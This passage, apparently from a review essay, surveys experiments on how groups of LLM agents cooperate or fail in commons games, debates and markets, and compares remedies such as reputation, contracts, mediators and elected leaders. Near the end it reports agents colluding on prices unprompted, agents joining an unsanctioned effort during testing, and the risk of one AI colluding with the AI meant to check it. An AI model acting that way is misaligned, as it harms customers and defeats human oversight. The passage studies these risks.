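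Unlike Ostrom's irrigators, they also couldn't talk to each other or see how much the others took. At least two of the three models are small, cheap versions, so larger ones might do better.

### Bosses and kings

Borah's main interest was unequal power. He adapted an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had run with 280 people in groups of four. In some groups all four members chose at once, while in others one member chose last, after seeing the other three's choices. If the last member is a "boss", they can take up to $30, like everyone else. If they are a "king", they can take everything that is left. In another version, the king first announces how much the pool contains and can lie about it. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

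| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A boss moves last but has no right to take more than the others. Even so, three models that had always survived with equal power usually failed under a boss. Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 35% lower with a boss than with equal power, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie.

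Ignorance can't explain much of this. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a quiz, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and its groups collapsed in the first round. The other three agents couldn't prevent this by understanding the arithmetic, because one agent can empty the pool. Another model, o4-mini, recognised every false announcement in a quiz, but its groups collapsed almost as fast when the king could lie.

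The agents knew how many rounds remained. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, as selfish players do when nobody can punish them afterwards. GPT-4o kings behaved most like people, while kings running on smaller models took three to four times as much. The comparison with people is loose because the people played only one round.

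### When users copy what works

Most people who use an AI agent will never see its individual decisions. They choose a model, give it a general instruction and notice how well they do. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if these users then copy each other. Automated programs have already caused collective problems in practice. For example, programs that collect training data for language models have accidentally overloaded some small code-hosting websites.

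Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, sometimes telling them to benefit the group and sometimes to be selfish. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Because the programs could play without further calls to the models, the researchers could test 9,216 strategies in groups of up to 256.

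They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. After each set of games, users compared their results with those of another user chosen at random, and tended to copy the other user's choices if the other user had done better. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with total earnings scaled from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Unselfish users, groups of 4 | Unselfish users, groups of 64 |
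|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Unselfish users probably lasted better in small groups because of group selection, described earlier. If half the users are unselfish, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only unselfish users, and others may copy them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only unselfish users.

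Part of the difference comes from the design of the public goods game. Each contribution doubles in value and everyone shares the result equally, so contributors get back 50% of their contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. A version that kept this return constant, like the token game described earlier, would show how much harm group size does by itself.

The instruction to be selfish produced different strategies from different models. Groups consisting only of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game because those strategies often contributed until the last round. Groups of GPT's selfish strategies scored close to the minimum possible. The simulation leaves out reasons not to copy a richer neighbour, such as loyalty to a brand or the trouble of switching.

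Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, found that copying helped little even when the agents did it themselves. Their agents fish without knowing the formula that links effort to earnings. They see their own results and those of a few others, can pay to punish someone, and vote each round on a norm written in plain words, such as a limit on fishing. A run ends when the fish stock collapses or the first agent starves, so catching too little also counts as failure.

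The researchers tested seven models ten times in each condition, for up to 50 rounds. When fish reproduced slowly, groups of larger models lasted longer if they began with unselfish norms, while groups of smaller models soon collapsed whatever their starting norms. When fish reproduced quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some unselfish groups of smaller models caught so little that they starved.

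With three of the models, the researchers also removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that had only the information about success lasted 18, and an agent that copies the most successful fisher may be copying the one that is depleting the lake. Groups that had only the vote lasted 27.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

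DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its success is surprising because Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, that reasoning models were worse at cooperating than ordinary ones.

They adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose a group and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could then pay to reward or punish each other. The table shows the average contribution and how often agents gave 5 tokens or fewer.

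| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Gave 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% |

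The two o1 models free-rode heavily. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could be responsible. The three versions of o3-mini differ only in how much they reason, so they make a fairer comparison. Among them, more reasoning raised the average contribution, though at high effort many agents gave almost everything while others gave almost nothing.

The prompt also didn't give the agents a goal. A model that treats the situation as an exercise in game theory may look for the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. This would explain why the o1 models did badly without implying that they would cheat a colleague on a real task.

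Later studies don't show a general link between reasoning and selfishness either. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated their hardest condition with more reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.46 to 0.10, while GPT's and Grok's hardly changed. In Borah's game with equal power, o3 always kept the pool going, but the smaller reasoning model o4-mini usually didn't. None of these experiments repeated the original game with newer models, so the original finding still stands, but only for o1.

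### Failing together without being selfish

Agents that work for the same user can fail as a team even though they have no reason to free ride on each other. In 2025 Tim Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes, first alone and then in pairs. In a pair, each agent saw only part of the maze, and the two had to agree on a route. Many models that did well alone did much worse in pairs, even with a copy of themselves, which the researchers called the collaboration gap. A few small models failed almost completely with certain partners.

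Pairs of agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. If one agent counts the rows of a maze from the top and the other counts from the bottom, both can describe their part correctly and still walk into a wall. The risk of misunderstanding also grows with each message. If two agents exchange twenty messages, each with a 97% chance of being understood correctly, the chance that all twenty are understood is only 54%.

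For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners about working with language models. Even when the work went back and forth like a conversation, the person usually had to notice misunderstandings, fill in missing assumptions and steer the model back to the task. Teams tried to prevent such problems by narrowing the task and asking the model to restate what it had understood. Two agents working without a person lack this help unless a designer builds it in.

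Agents also have trouble with hidden profiles, in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine facts they hold separately. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado adapted hidden-profile experiments for groups of language models in 2025. Their groups chose correctly only about 30% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right about 80% of the time. The models could evidently weigh the facts, but the groups often settled on an answer from what every member knew, without asking whether the others knew more.

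Friendliness can make this worse. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they felt about each other, how far they trusted each other or how much weight to give each other's opinions. In GovSim, however, groups of three copies of one model did clearly better with positive relations than with negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

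The researchers then had teams of three different models debate 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows one team's results on questions where its members initially disagreed, depending on whether the researchers told them to be receptive or resistant to each other's opinions.

| How the debate ended | Resistant | Receptive |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed on the right answer | 23% | 45% |
| All agreed on a wrong answer | 11% | 32% |
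| No agreement | 66% | 23% |

Receptive agents unanimously agreed on the right answer twice as often as resistant ones, but on a wrong answer almost three times as often. Unanimous answers were therefore right 67% of the time with the resistant team and 58% with the receptive one. This was one of the clearest cases, and the effect varied between teams and tests. Still, in 10 of 12 comparisons, teams with fully positive relations gave fewer correct majority answers than teams whose instructions didn't mention relations.

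More practical tasks show a similar mixture of problems. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of agent teams that wrote software or solved mathematics problems, and identified fourteen kinds of failure. Some came from poor instructions, a badly designed team or inadequate checking of the finished work. About a third arose between the agents, for example when one ignored another's advice, withheld useful information or guessed instead of asking. In the terms of DeDeo and colleagues, these agents had aligned values but misaligned actions.

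### How far to trust the simulations

A model may do well in a game because its training data included the game. The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons appear in many textbooks, and GovSim has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. A model could therefore know that 10 tons is the right answer in GovSim without having learned restraint. Partly for this reason, Gupta and colleagues hid the link between actions and earnings.

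Small changes in wording also affect results more than they should. GovSim's lake, pasture and river scenarios use the same mathematics, but the models did best with the lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because fish alone are simpler to think about than sheep and grass together. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, three agents did worse at GovSim in 11 of 12 comparisons when told that their relations were neutral than when told nothing about their relations. People would be unlikely to start overfishing for that reason. A result from one prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

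Most of these societies consist of copies of one model. In the energy experiment, for example, four copies see nearly the same situation and probably make similar mistakes, so if one draws too much, the others are likely to do so too. A group of different models might avoid this, or it might coordinate less well because its members reason differently. The agents people use come from competing companies and have different instructions, so experiments with copies may not predict which will happen.

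The number of runs is often very small. When o3 had a boss, it survived in two of five runs, which is compatible with a true survival rate from about 5% to 85%. A model that failed all five runs might still succeed up to half the time. Borah, and Piatti and colleagues, also set their models to always choose the most likely next word, so repeated runs can be nearly identical. In Borah's game with equal power, Llama-3.3-70B earned the same total in all five runs, so they may contain little more information than one.

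Studies with different rules and models have found that groups do worse when a resource is scarce or one member has far more power than the others. These large differences are much more reliable than rankings of individual models, such as the finding that GPT-4o is a better king than o3.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Since early 2026, researchers have also been able to observe agents outside experiments. In January the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to read. Within days, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned all of these agents, and that a person could easily post as an agent.

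The agents wrote a great deal but had few conversations. David Holtz analysed the site's first days and found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply, while about a third of all messages were exact copies of others. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou looked for signs that agents learned from each other, and found that they hardly adapted to those they interacted with and that none gained lasting influence.

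One likely reason is that reading a post doesn't change the language model behind an agent. The agent can carry a lesson into its next conversation only if its software saves the lesson and retrieves it at the right time. Without this, a million agents can't build on each other's discoveries as well as the homing pigeons that passed on their routes did. But these studies cover only the first weeks of one site, and agents with better memories may behave differently.

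When agents do manage to work together, their cooperation need not serve people. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had joined in an effort in July that nobody had sanctioned. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite market simulations in which language-model agents colluded or divided up the market without explicit instructions to do so. Sellers in such an arrangement are cooperating in the ordinary sense, because each gives up the chance to win customers by undercutting the rest, but they do so at their customers' expense.

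## Designing AI systems that cooperate

Most AI research aims to make a single system better at its own task. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should also help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It names four capacities that this requires and illustrates them with self-driving cars.

A self-driving car needs understanding to recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't noticed it, and communication to warn the drivers behind it about debris on the road. It needs commitment to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, because another driver will make room only if the car is certain to keep moving rather than stay in front. Drivers as a group also need institutions, such as a well-designed congestion charge.

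Researchers have since worked on all four. The opponent-shaping methods described earlier attempt to understand a partner by modeling how it learns. Work on communication includes Meta's program Cicero, which learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private. In 2022 it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. A 2024 contest at the NeurIPS conference put language-model agents into social dilemmas described in words. Researchers tested commitments and institutions among such agents mostly in 2025 and 2026.

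### Comparing the remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies under the same conditions. It used six language model versions from 2024 and 2025 and told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

Without any remedy, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This is further evidence that reasoning alone does not explain selfish play, though agents told to maximise their own points have little reason to cooperate in a single round.

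The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually moved to the models that earned more.

| Remedy | All six models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
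| Reputation, showing only the partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column seems to contradict Willis and colleagues, who found that cooperation shrank when users copied whatever worked. The results probably differ because a good remedy makes cooperation more successful, so copying success spreads it. But the simulated users could choose only among six existing models. In reality, a developer could train a new model to exploit the remedy.

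Tewolde and colleagues also proved that repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation among rational players. Remedies that depend on further rounds work only if those rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The differences between remedies in the table therefore reflect how well these agents used each one, and the ranking might change with other agents.

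### Repeated play

Repeated play can sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. By the condition derived earlier, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 0.5. *CoopEval* sets this chance at 0.8 and shows each agent the last three rounds.

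That should have been enough, but three of the models often defected in the first round of the two harder games. This broke Axelrod's rule of never defecting first, and a partner that retaliates will then defect too. Changing the chance of another round made little difference, so the models may respond to the general idea of a repeated game more than to how long it is likely to last.

Repeated play is the easiest remedy to set up because it needs no outside authority, but its benefit is easily lost. When Tewolde and colleagues gave agents a new partner every round, cooperation fell by about half or more, even though agents could see each new partner's record.

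### Reputation

The trouble arose partly because the agents misused the records. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. They also did worse when they could see what a partner's earlier partners had done, although norms such as stern judging depend on that information. People may have a similar difficulty, since experiments suggest they usually judge others by simple rules.

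*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from another experiment, which gave 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini a reputation system. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner, gave it a score from −1 to 1 and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It could also gossip to other agents. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

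| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Keeping an investment deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The most likely reason the two experiments' results differ is that Ren's agents could drop bad partners, while those in *CoopEval* had to play randomly assigned ones. Ren's cooperators formed clusters and left defectors isolated, much as people did in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. But some of Ren's agents also started with instructions to care about the group, so partner choice may not fully explain the difference. Letting the *CoopEval* agents refuse partners would be a good test of how much partner choice matters.

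Gossip added little here because 20 agents can soon learn about each other directly. Agents in a market of a million would have to rely on gossip much more, and a buyer who had never met a dishonest seller would get no warning if hardly anyone reported that seller. These agents might not report enough, because about 90% of their gossip was praise, whereas people readily pass on complaints.

### Sanctions and the size of a fine

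When people can pay to punish free riders, they usually contribute more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and agents in a public goods game with this option. The option raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

The agents punished players who had contributed. People sometimes do this too, partly out of revenge, as in the 16-city study. Revenge doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. The models that punished contributors most did so from round 1, before any agent had been punished.

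A designer can avoid this by letting a program impose the fines. That also removes the temptation to leave the punishing to others (second-order free riding), which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues built into their experiment with agents. The designer then has to decide how large the fines should be.

In the four-player token game, a player gains 0.6 points by withholding a token. If the program detects a withheld token with probability p and charges a fine F, withholding loses money on average when

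p × F > 0.6.

If the program detects half of all violations, the fine must be above 1.2 points per token. If it detects only 10%, the fine must be above 6. A player who withholds all 20 tokens would then owe more than 120 points, but a free rider among three full contributors ends the round with only 44. If the program can't take more than that, it must detect at least 27% of such violations, however large the stated fine is.

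Mistakes make matters worse. Suppose the program also wrongly fines contributed tokens with probability e. Honest players now face fines too, so the condition becomes

(p − e) × F > 0.6.

| Withheld tokens detected | Contributed tokens wrongly fined | Fine must be above | Honest player's average loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.33 | 0.07 |
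| 10% | 5% | 12 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 10% | no fine works | – |

When everybody contributes, each player gains 0.6 points per token. In the fourth row, wrongful fines cancel this gain, so honest players end up no better off than if they had all kept their tokens. In this game, the program has to detect violations more than twice as often as it accuses the innocent, unless the fines go back to the group. Returning the fines would reduce the waste but also give members a reason to accuse each other.

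Improving monitoring therefore usually works better than raising fines. The communities Ostrom studied could start with small penalties, probably because neighbours saw most violations and offenders expected to stay there. The calculation assumes that agents respond to average payoffs. The parents in Haifa didn't respond to their fine as its designers hoped, and a language model may not either.

### Contracts and mediators

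Players can agree to a contract that changes the payoffs. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, suppose the contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for defecting too. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, even between strangers who will never meet again.

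In the closest study of people, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found that laboratory groups that talked and chose their own fines came close to the best possible return. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. The group often needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did.

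Agents were worse at writing contracts for a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return. Most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. Contracts also let some agents do well at others' expense. The non-reasoning version of Gemini earned 114% of the normal reward for cooperation, while Claude earned 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. A contract also requires someone who can see what each party did and transfer the money. Even then, money may be poor compensation for losing something a person is attached to.

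A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everybody can read in advance. It doesn't need to move any money. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. A player who delegates while the other stays out gets what defecting would have earned, so delegating is no riskier than defecting.

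The mediator does what conditional cooperators try to do themselves, but without delay and without giving slightly less than others. The theory behind it is strong, but its link to experiments with people is mostly an analogy. The *CoopEval* agents usually proposed sensible mediators for the prisoner's dilemma, but two of the models often failed to use them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

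Delegation also concentrates power. Everyone has to trust the mediator to follow its published plan, and anyone who takes control of the mediator controls every player who has delegated to it.

### Elected leaders

Ostrom found that communities did better when most users could help change the rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of this by adding elections to GovSim, the lake simulation. In each of up to six cycles, four candidates proposed plans for the shared resource and the other agents voted. The winner reported on the catch and opened the discussion, but every agent still chose its own catch.

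The researchers gave the candidates characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. They also caught 17% more than groups whose leader was fixed from the start. Voters clearly preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

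Still, holding an election was worse than having a good leader. The average total catches below are for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed leader who cares about the group | 221 | 5.8 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

Elections here help protect groups from being stuck with the last kind of leader, but they do little to restrain the losing candidates, who keep fishing. When GPT-4o agents could deceive each other and most candidates were self-interested, elections hardly helped, and groups lasted 1.8 cycles, about as long as those without leaders. Competitive candidates took about 24 units per cycle, although a sustainable share was around 6.

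The groups with and without leaders also differed in ways besides leadership. The leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral voters, while the groups with leaders included candidates, some of whom had instructions to put the group first and caught very little. Leaders also saw how much each agent had taken. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a few generous members and better monitoring, which a group could have without an election.

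### Laws that a program enforces

A losing candidate can't ignore a rule that controls what the candidate is able to catch. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents wrote their laws as short Python programs. A separate program tested each law on a copy of the lake and showed voters the law's likely effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. It could cap catches, move resources between agents or expel a member.

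Each of the five agents needed 7 units per round or it eventually starved. With plentiful fish, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75% with it. Each condition had 40 runs across eight models. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance after accounting for the study's several comparisons.

Laws made no clear difference when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. The group could survive only by removing someone in time or by drawing on savings. No run met the standard without laws, and only one in 40 did with them.

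Laws expelling a named member were the second most common kind the agents proposed, but only 1.6% of them passed. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start helped far more, and all five agents survived in 10 of 40 runs. A shortage of 7 units per round adds up to 84 over twelve rounds, so the reserve can cover it if the agents agree on sharing it. Letting the agents reason for longer raised the success rate by the same amount, but those groups succeeded by expelling members.

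The most worrying result came from replaying the vote on one law with small changes. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen only in some later round. Two thirds of the voters described the removal in their own words when it was delayed, so most had noticed it. Adding one sentence about duty to the community or about self-interest could also change the share of agents who accepted their own removal, from 91% to 2.5%.

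Whoever writes the ballot may have more influence than the voters. Even a designer who enforces laws perfectly can be enforcing laws that passed because of how a summary was worded. At a minimum, previews should show a law's effects in later crises as well as today.

### Designs for shared knowledge

Fines and contracts do little to help a group that wants the right answer but doesn't know which facts it is missing. Research on people suggests three designs for such groups, but there is much less evidence that they work for AI agents than there is for designs that address social dilemmas.

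The simplest approach is to reward contributions. In the first section's example of the repair fix, paying the author the equivalent of 0.6% of the time that readers save would compensate for the hour spent writing it. Hung and Plott's experiment supports this idea, since people revealed more of their private evidence when they earned money for a correct majority decision. The experiment is only an analogy for AI agents. An agent paid per note can write ten thousand useless ones, so payment would have to depend on whether a note later helped somebody.

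Groups also need to keep their sources independent. Suppose three agents each consult a different source that is right 80% of the time. If the sources' errors are independent, a majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. If all three agents read the same page, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time. A system could attach the original source to each claim, so that agents count sources rather than repetitions. Derex and Boyd's experiment with partly separated groups supports the value of independence for people. For AI, support comes from the theoretical work on local systems and from the debates that Shen and colleagues ran, in which receptive agents agreed more often on wrong answers.

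A third possibility is a directory of who knows what, modelled on transactive memory. The radio-building experiment showed that transactive memory helped small groups of people who had trained together, but we don't yet know whether a directory would help agents with hidden profiles. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, points out that people often misjudge the limits of their own expertise. A directory based on which questions each member has answered correctly should therefore be more reliable than one based on members' descriptions of their own expertise.

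According to the same review, a remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, detailed explanations of an AI system's advice can overload people until they accept the advice without checking. Source labels and directories also give people more to read, so they should probably stay in the background until members disagree. None of these designs makes the advice worse, as the proposal to limit AI accuracy would.

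### When agents cooperate against everyone else

The main objection to this line of research is that agents which cooperate well can also collude. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge customers more than competing firms normally would, although they couldn't communicate. They kept prices high through direct reciprocity. If one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both went back to high prices.

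Tsvetkova and colleagues likewise report that such programs often collude more than people do in small experimental markets, and that studies of petrol stations and online shops support the experiments. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the programs need long training and that a competitor might exploit them. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models, which need no such training, also arrived at high prices on their own. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went.

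The mathematics is the same as for repeated cooperation. Suppose n sellers share a profit of 100 by all keeping their prices high. A seller who undercuts the rest takes nearly 100 once, and nothing after the price war begins. Putting these numbers into the earlier condition, sellers can keep colluding only if each values the next round at no less than

1 − 1/n

of the current one. Two sellers need a value of at least 0.5, while ten need 0.9. One impatient seller can break up the arrangement.

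*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, and examines what happens when the agents differ. Real markets may therefore be less prone to collusion than simulated ones, and regulators have a reason to care whether competing shops use the same model. Variety isn't a complete protection, though, since different agents can also learn to collude.

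*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents may want the same thing but fail to coordinate, they may come into conflict, or they may collude. Making agents more cooperative should reduce conflict, but it could make collusion more likely. Besides fixing prices, AI systems could collude when one is meant to check another's work, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

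One reply is to ask whose welfare counts. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of cooperative skill, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can do harm when the cooperating agents ignore everyone else. On this view, sellers who fix prices aren't cooperating well, because buyers lose more than sellers gain. The kind of alignment review that DeDeo and colleagues recommend for new policies could include the buyers. But somebody still has to build concern for buyers into an agent whose owner profits from high prices.

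Another reply is to use the remedies selectively. A platform that hosts competing sellers can refuse to enforce contracts about prices and stop rivals from delegating to a common mediator. In 2024 the United States Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and alleged that it used competing landlords' private data to keep rents high. Such a service is close to a mediator in the technical sense. The platform could also make retaliation harder by hiding sellers' prices from their rivals, though customers need to see those prices.

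A third proposal is to restrain agents with published rules outside the models. *Institutional AI* (2026) suggests using "governance graphs" to do this in markets where firms decide how much to produce. Authorities would have to distinguish collusion from an innocent response to higher costs. As with other fines, a penalty that often falls on honest firms may do more harm than good.

### Agents that people can copy, inspect and reset

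Some findings about human cooperation apply to machines better than others. Incentives are the same for any player trying to earn points, so the conditions for repeated cooperation or an effective fine apply to both people and machines. Findings that depend on anger, guilt or the wish to look good are less likely to transfer, as shown by the agents that punished the wrong players and gossiped mostly in praise. Tsvetkova and colleagues also describe machines as more predictable than people and harder to influence, so social pressure may affect them less.

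Copying causes trouble for reputations and votes. An operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start it again under a new name, which a person can't easily do. Since the *CoopEval* agents treated strangers better than partners who had just cooperated, a cheat would gain by restarting often. An operator could also enter fifty copies in an election. Reputations and votes should therefore belong to the person or company behind the agents. This would have an advantage over human reputation, because one copy's behaviour is good evidence about the others.

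Programs can make a kind of commitment that people can't, because their code can be inspected. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program might cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate in a single round, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. This works for short programs, but nobody can tell how a large language model will act by reading its billions of numbers. Even readable code isn't always enough, since the agents that voted on deferred expulsions still passed about a third of them when they saw the full program.

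Resetting an agent's memory weakens direct reciprocity. Let w be the chance that two agents play another round, and m the chance that an agent who was cheated still remembers it. Cheating does better than cooperating unless w × m is at least the threshold that w alone would have to meet if agents always remembered. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that threshold is 0.5. If another round is 90% likely but the cheated agent remembers only half the time, w × m is 0.45, so cheating does better.

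Resetting agents' memories can end a feud that began with a mistake, which two tit-for-tat players can't do by themselves. A designer could get some of the benefits of both remembering and forgetting by keeping the record of past behaviour outside the agents, where a reset doesn't erase it, and letting entries expire after a period of good behaviour.
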